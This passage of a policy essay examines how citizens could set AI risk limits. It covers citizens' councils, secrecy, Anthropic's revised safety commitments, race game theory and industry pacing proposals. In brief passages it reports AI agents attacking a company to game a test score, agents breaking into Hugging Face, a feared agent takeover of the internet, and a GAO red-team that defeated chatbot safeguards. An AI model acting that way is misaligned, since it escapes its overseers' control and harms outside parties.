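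A regulator could adapt the Polis score to look for a risk limit that people with different outlooks would accept. In this invented example, a group hopeful about AI and a group worried about it vote on three limits for the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

| Proposed limit | Hopeful group agreeing | Worried group agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 30% | 0.24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
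| 1 in 100,000 | 35% | 85% | 0.30 |

The middle limit does best, with three-quarters of each group in favour. But its score would not have reached 0.723, the cut-off for the public constitution. The researchers chose that cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's document. A regulator would need a better reason for its cut-off and would have to announce the cut-off before the vote.

The programmes have therefore produced methods that a public body could use, but their results give a company little authority to say that the public has approved its decisions.

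### Whether a People's AI Constitution Council would reach thresholds

Frazier's June 2026 proposal would give citizens more power than any of the companies' programmes do. His People's AI Constitution Council would consist of 100 Americans chosen by lot for two-year terms, after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. Developers could ignore the choice unless they wanted federal contracts that require models trained on one of the three.

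The contracts would give the council influence without a new power to punish companies. Frazier prefers this to leaving constitutions to Congress, which many Americans distrust. He also cites Meta, which let users vote on some platform policies but abandoned the votes after low turnout. A council of 100 people with a fixed term would not depend on millions of users taking an interest.

The council would address thresholds only indirectly. Its members could prefer a constitution with a stricter rule against helping with biological research, and so influence what a model refuses to do. But a constitution covers how a model should behave once a company has decided to build it, not which capabilities should make the company stop training or how secure the model must be against theft. A model may also fail to follow its constitution, and attackers may get around its refusals.

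The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check the candidate constitutions for undue risks and test how models trained on each one perform. If advances in capabilities made a constitution inadequate, the centre could reconvene the council and suggest amendments. Experts would thus decide when a new danger called for a response, leaving citizens to decide only how to change the constitution.

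Frazier could extend the plan by also asking the council to choose among safety frameworks. The council's three months of training would be far longer than the few days most citizens' panels have had, and comparing complete frameworks would be easier than writing one. The government could then buy only from developers that followed an approved framework.

That condition would have to cover all of a developer's models, including those it uses only internally. Frazier would let companies sell the government a model that follows an approved constitution while selling other customers models trained to different standards. This is reasonable for tone or political balance, because customers can want different things. It would not work for a limit on catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model sold to someone else could still harm the public the council represents.

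## Speed, secrecy and competition as obstacles to public decisions

A citizens' council with authority over all of a developer's models could still decide too late. Its organisers might need two months to recruit members, three months of weekends for evidence and discussion, and another month to agree on a text. On that schedule, a council that started on February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect, would have finished in late August. By then Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, at intervals of 27 to 43 days, and OpenAI had found that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. New models also arrive every few months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later.

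### Whether citizens are too slow

Legislatures are even slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress can take to pass a law.

Experts have trouble keeping up too, and citizens who waited for conclusive evidence would face the same delays. Anthropic wrote in February that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

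The public would also have had fewer decisions to make than the number of revisions suggests. Three of Anthropic's four later revisions reworded a capability threshold, each time, by the company's account, to better describe a danger it already had in mind. The other gave its trustees more power over external reviews. Only the February rewrite changed what the company promises about the overall level of risk. Citizens who had already set a limit on that risk could have left the rewording to specialists and objected only in February. They would still have needed someone to warn them if a new wording loosened a threshold.

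A permanent panel would save months of recruitment and introductory lessons. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that panels chosen by lot can keep pace with technology because they can reconvene quickly. Its main example, the French climate convention, took seven long weekends, but its members were new to the subject and wrote 149 proposals. A trained panel with one question about one threshold might need only one weekend. Landemore's August 2026 plan addresses the uncertainty about timing with a quick first draft that would stand if time ran out.

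*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that citizens set bounds beforehand and officials act within them, since officials can act faster than any panel. This works for emergencies that somebody foresaw. An assembly meeting in 2025 might have decided what to do if a model helped a criminal, but it would probably not have considered hundreds of AI agents attacking another company to find out how a test would score them. But it could have chosen a default for surprises, such as suspending the model involved until the panel had met.

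### What has to stay secret

Some test results would help an attacker if a developer published them. They include the exact advice that got a novice past a difficult step in making a weapon, the wording of requests that defeated a model's safeguards, unpatched software flaws, and gaps in the security protecting the model. Specialists call true but dangerous information like this an information hazard. Anthropic's policy also lets the company redact trade secrets, personal details and anything it has a legal duty to withhold. Trade secrets are valuable to competitors, but protecting them is a much weaker reason than preventing attacks for withholding information the public needs to judge a risk.

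Test results can often be useful to the public even with the dangerous details removed. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress. Its staff posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce usable plans for bombing a target and sabotaging the power grid, in under 12 hours each time. Citizens can learn from this that the safeguards failed, and how quickly, without seeing the plans.

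Courts have long trusted lay people with secrets. Under the US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge may let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. The security procedures issued under the Act do not require jurors to have a clearance. In England in 2014, a jury heard much of Erol Incedal's terrorism trial in private and was ordered never to reveal what it had heard.

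In a jury trial, the defence can object that a summary of evidence is misleading, and a judge who has read the original decides. A citizens' panel on AI would lack this check. If only the developer had seen its test results and it summarised them for the panel, the members could not tell what had been left out. They would need their own specialist with full access to the results and a duty to object to misleading summaries.

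Anthropic's external reviewers come close to that role. They receive the report with only the redactions the law requires, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They say whether the hidden material matters to any disagreement they have with the company, and whether the redactions reasonably balance Anthropic's interests against society's interest in transparency. Specialists have no special authority on that last question, and a panel of citizens could answer it once the reviewers had described the kind of material that was missing.

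Full access for dozens of citizens would be harder to obtain. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy gave the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. The policy now guarantees it to only 200 employees, because the company wants to restrict some sensitive material internally as well. But people can say without seeing the report how much risk they would accept, as the Australian survey showed. Secrecy is mainly an obstacle to checking whether a particular model stays within the limit they chose.

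### Why Anthropic no longer promises to act alone

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, saying that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

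Anthropic's old promise of strong safeguards was weaker than many people thought. GovAI points to a footnote that would have let the company lower them if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security that would stop a foreign state from stealing a model, but does not promise to do so on its own. It still promises to maintain its present protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

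GovAI accepts most of this reasoning. It adds that the old rules discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced an expensive pause. But it thinks Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to relax their own rules.

Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its automated-research threshold.

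| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
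| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises leave out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case that most worries people. Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table does not cover. It also judges for itself the strength of the evidence about its competitors.

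The promises may matter soon. According to Kornbluh, METR has found that Anthropic's models now improve roughly twice as fast as before, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI's growing share of the work. Anthropic's threshold requires the pace to double, with much the same cause. METR may have measured progress differently from the policy, but Anthropic will probably soon have to judge whether it has crossed the threshold and which row of the table applies.

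### What a limit could bind if foreign rivals ignored it

A public limit on a single company would have the same weakness as Anthropic's old promise. A national law would partly solve this, because every developer in the country would have to slow down together. It could also cover foreign companies that sell there, but it could not stop a developer abroad from training a dangerous model and releasing it elsewhere.

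Such a limit may still be worthwhile, depending on how the foreign developer reacts. As an invented example, suppose three domestic companies and one foreign company each create a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 4 in 1,000. A public limit then cuts the risk from each domestic company to 1 in 10,000. If nothing else changes, the total falls to 1.3 in 1,000. If the foreign company takes the lead and its own risk triples, the total is 3.3 in 1,000, which is still lower than before the limit. The total rises only if the foreign company's risk grows to more than 3.7 times its original level. Anyone who argues that a domestic limit makes the world more dangerous has to believe that it would add more risk abroad than it removes at home.

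A government can also restrain foreign developers by other means. In September the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China. Amodei wants the United States to seek further cooperation and keep its controls on chip exports. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Amodei also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and agrees with him. If they are right, the country could adopt some public limit without losing its lead. How strict the limit could be would depend on the size of that lead, which citizens would have to rely on officials and companies to estimate.

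### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Landemore and Tang think the competition is less hopeless than it looks. They describe one race between companies and a larger one between the American and Chinese governments, which gives American companies their main excuse for resisting binding rules. They compare both to a stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the stag would then escape. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing confidence that the others will stay.

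The table gives invented payoffs for one developer or country. Its rival's payoffs mirror them.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in a stag hunt, 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

In the stag hunt, a developer does best by doing whatever its rival does. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the rival will slow down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Assurance that raises *p* above this threshold can therefore end the race without changing what either side wants. More competitors make this harder. If a developer has four rivals, each 90% likely to slow down independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 65.6%, slightly below the two-thirds needed.

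In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets a higher payoff by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Assurance that the rival will hold back doesn't help, because a developer that was certain of this would race to take advantage of it. The players need a penalty for racing alone. If a developer that raced alone had an even chance of being caught and losing 4, its average payoff would be 3, less than the 4 it would get if both held back, and the game would be a stag hunt again.

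Much therefore depends on whether a lone winner would be better off than everyone would be after a joint slowdown. Landemore and Tang think it would not, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump seems to believe the opposite. Hendrix quotes his September reply to calls for a slowdown: "whoever wins AI, wins".

The disagreement is partly about the odds of disaster and partly about how bad it would be. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4, and racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. Racing alone is then worse than the slowdown only if the chance of disaster is above 20%. If disaster counts as −20, a chance above 4% is enough. Forecasters can argue about the probability, but citizens can judge how heavily to count the disaster. Their judgment would change the game only if governments acted on it, since a president who values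 the lead more than the public does would still face a prisoner's dilemma.

Even in a true stag hunt, each side has to see that the others are slowing down. Landemore and Tang propose that evaluators inside the companies collect this information and that their independent world assembly vouch for it. The assembly could decide what counts as keeping to the agreed pace, question the evaluators in public, and announce any breach, but it could not inspect a data centre itself.

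Rivals may not need a neutral witness. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's sites, so each government could trust what its own people had seen. An assembly would have to earn that kind of trust from both the US and Chinese governments, and members from countries that punish dissent might not feel free to speak. A stronger argument for an assembly is that it could represent the many countries that have no frontier developer and no inspectors of their own.

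### The companies' pacing proposals

The companies have their own plans for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the change of mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei fears that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, which is about as long as it takes to organise and run a large citizens' assembly.

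Amodei proposes that each frontier company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Within hours, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and made the same pledge.

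Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of going more slowly. But none of the three steps includes such deliberation. In the second, "democratic coordination," the word "democratic" refers to the companies being in democracies, not to voters taking part.

Outsiders objected to this arrangement. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) responds to Altman's remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". This is a judgement about tolerable risk, and Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make it. Austin also cites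 a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the company itself, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

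A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026)). Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

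Companies could get around a limit based only on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it more capable without improving its predictions. OpenAI proposes that AI labs agree on both the measure, which is a matter for specialists, and how far AI should be allowed to surpass people, which is not.

Amodei's second essay, published on the same day as OpenAI's statement, gives elected politicians a larger part. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Under Amodei's proposal, states could pass stricter laws, and companies could be sued even if they had complied with the law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. Lawsuits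 would give ordinary people some say, since American jurors could decide, after the harm was done, whether a company had taken reasonable care.

Citizens might want a full pause, but Amodei's essay also rules this out as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz doubts the underlying strategy of leading the race to raise everyone's standards, because he considers even the best standards in the industry woefully inadequate.

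The speed limit in Amodei's plan would help a citizens' panel more than any other part. It would legally require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh reports in *AI* (2026). In 60 days, a standing panel could meet for two or three weekends, question the evaluators and advise a regulator before the company used the model to develop its successor, but 14 days would leave time for little more than reading the summary.
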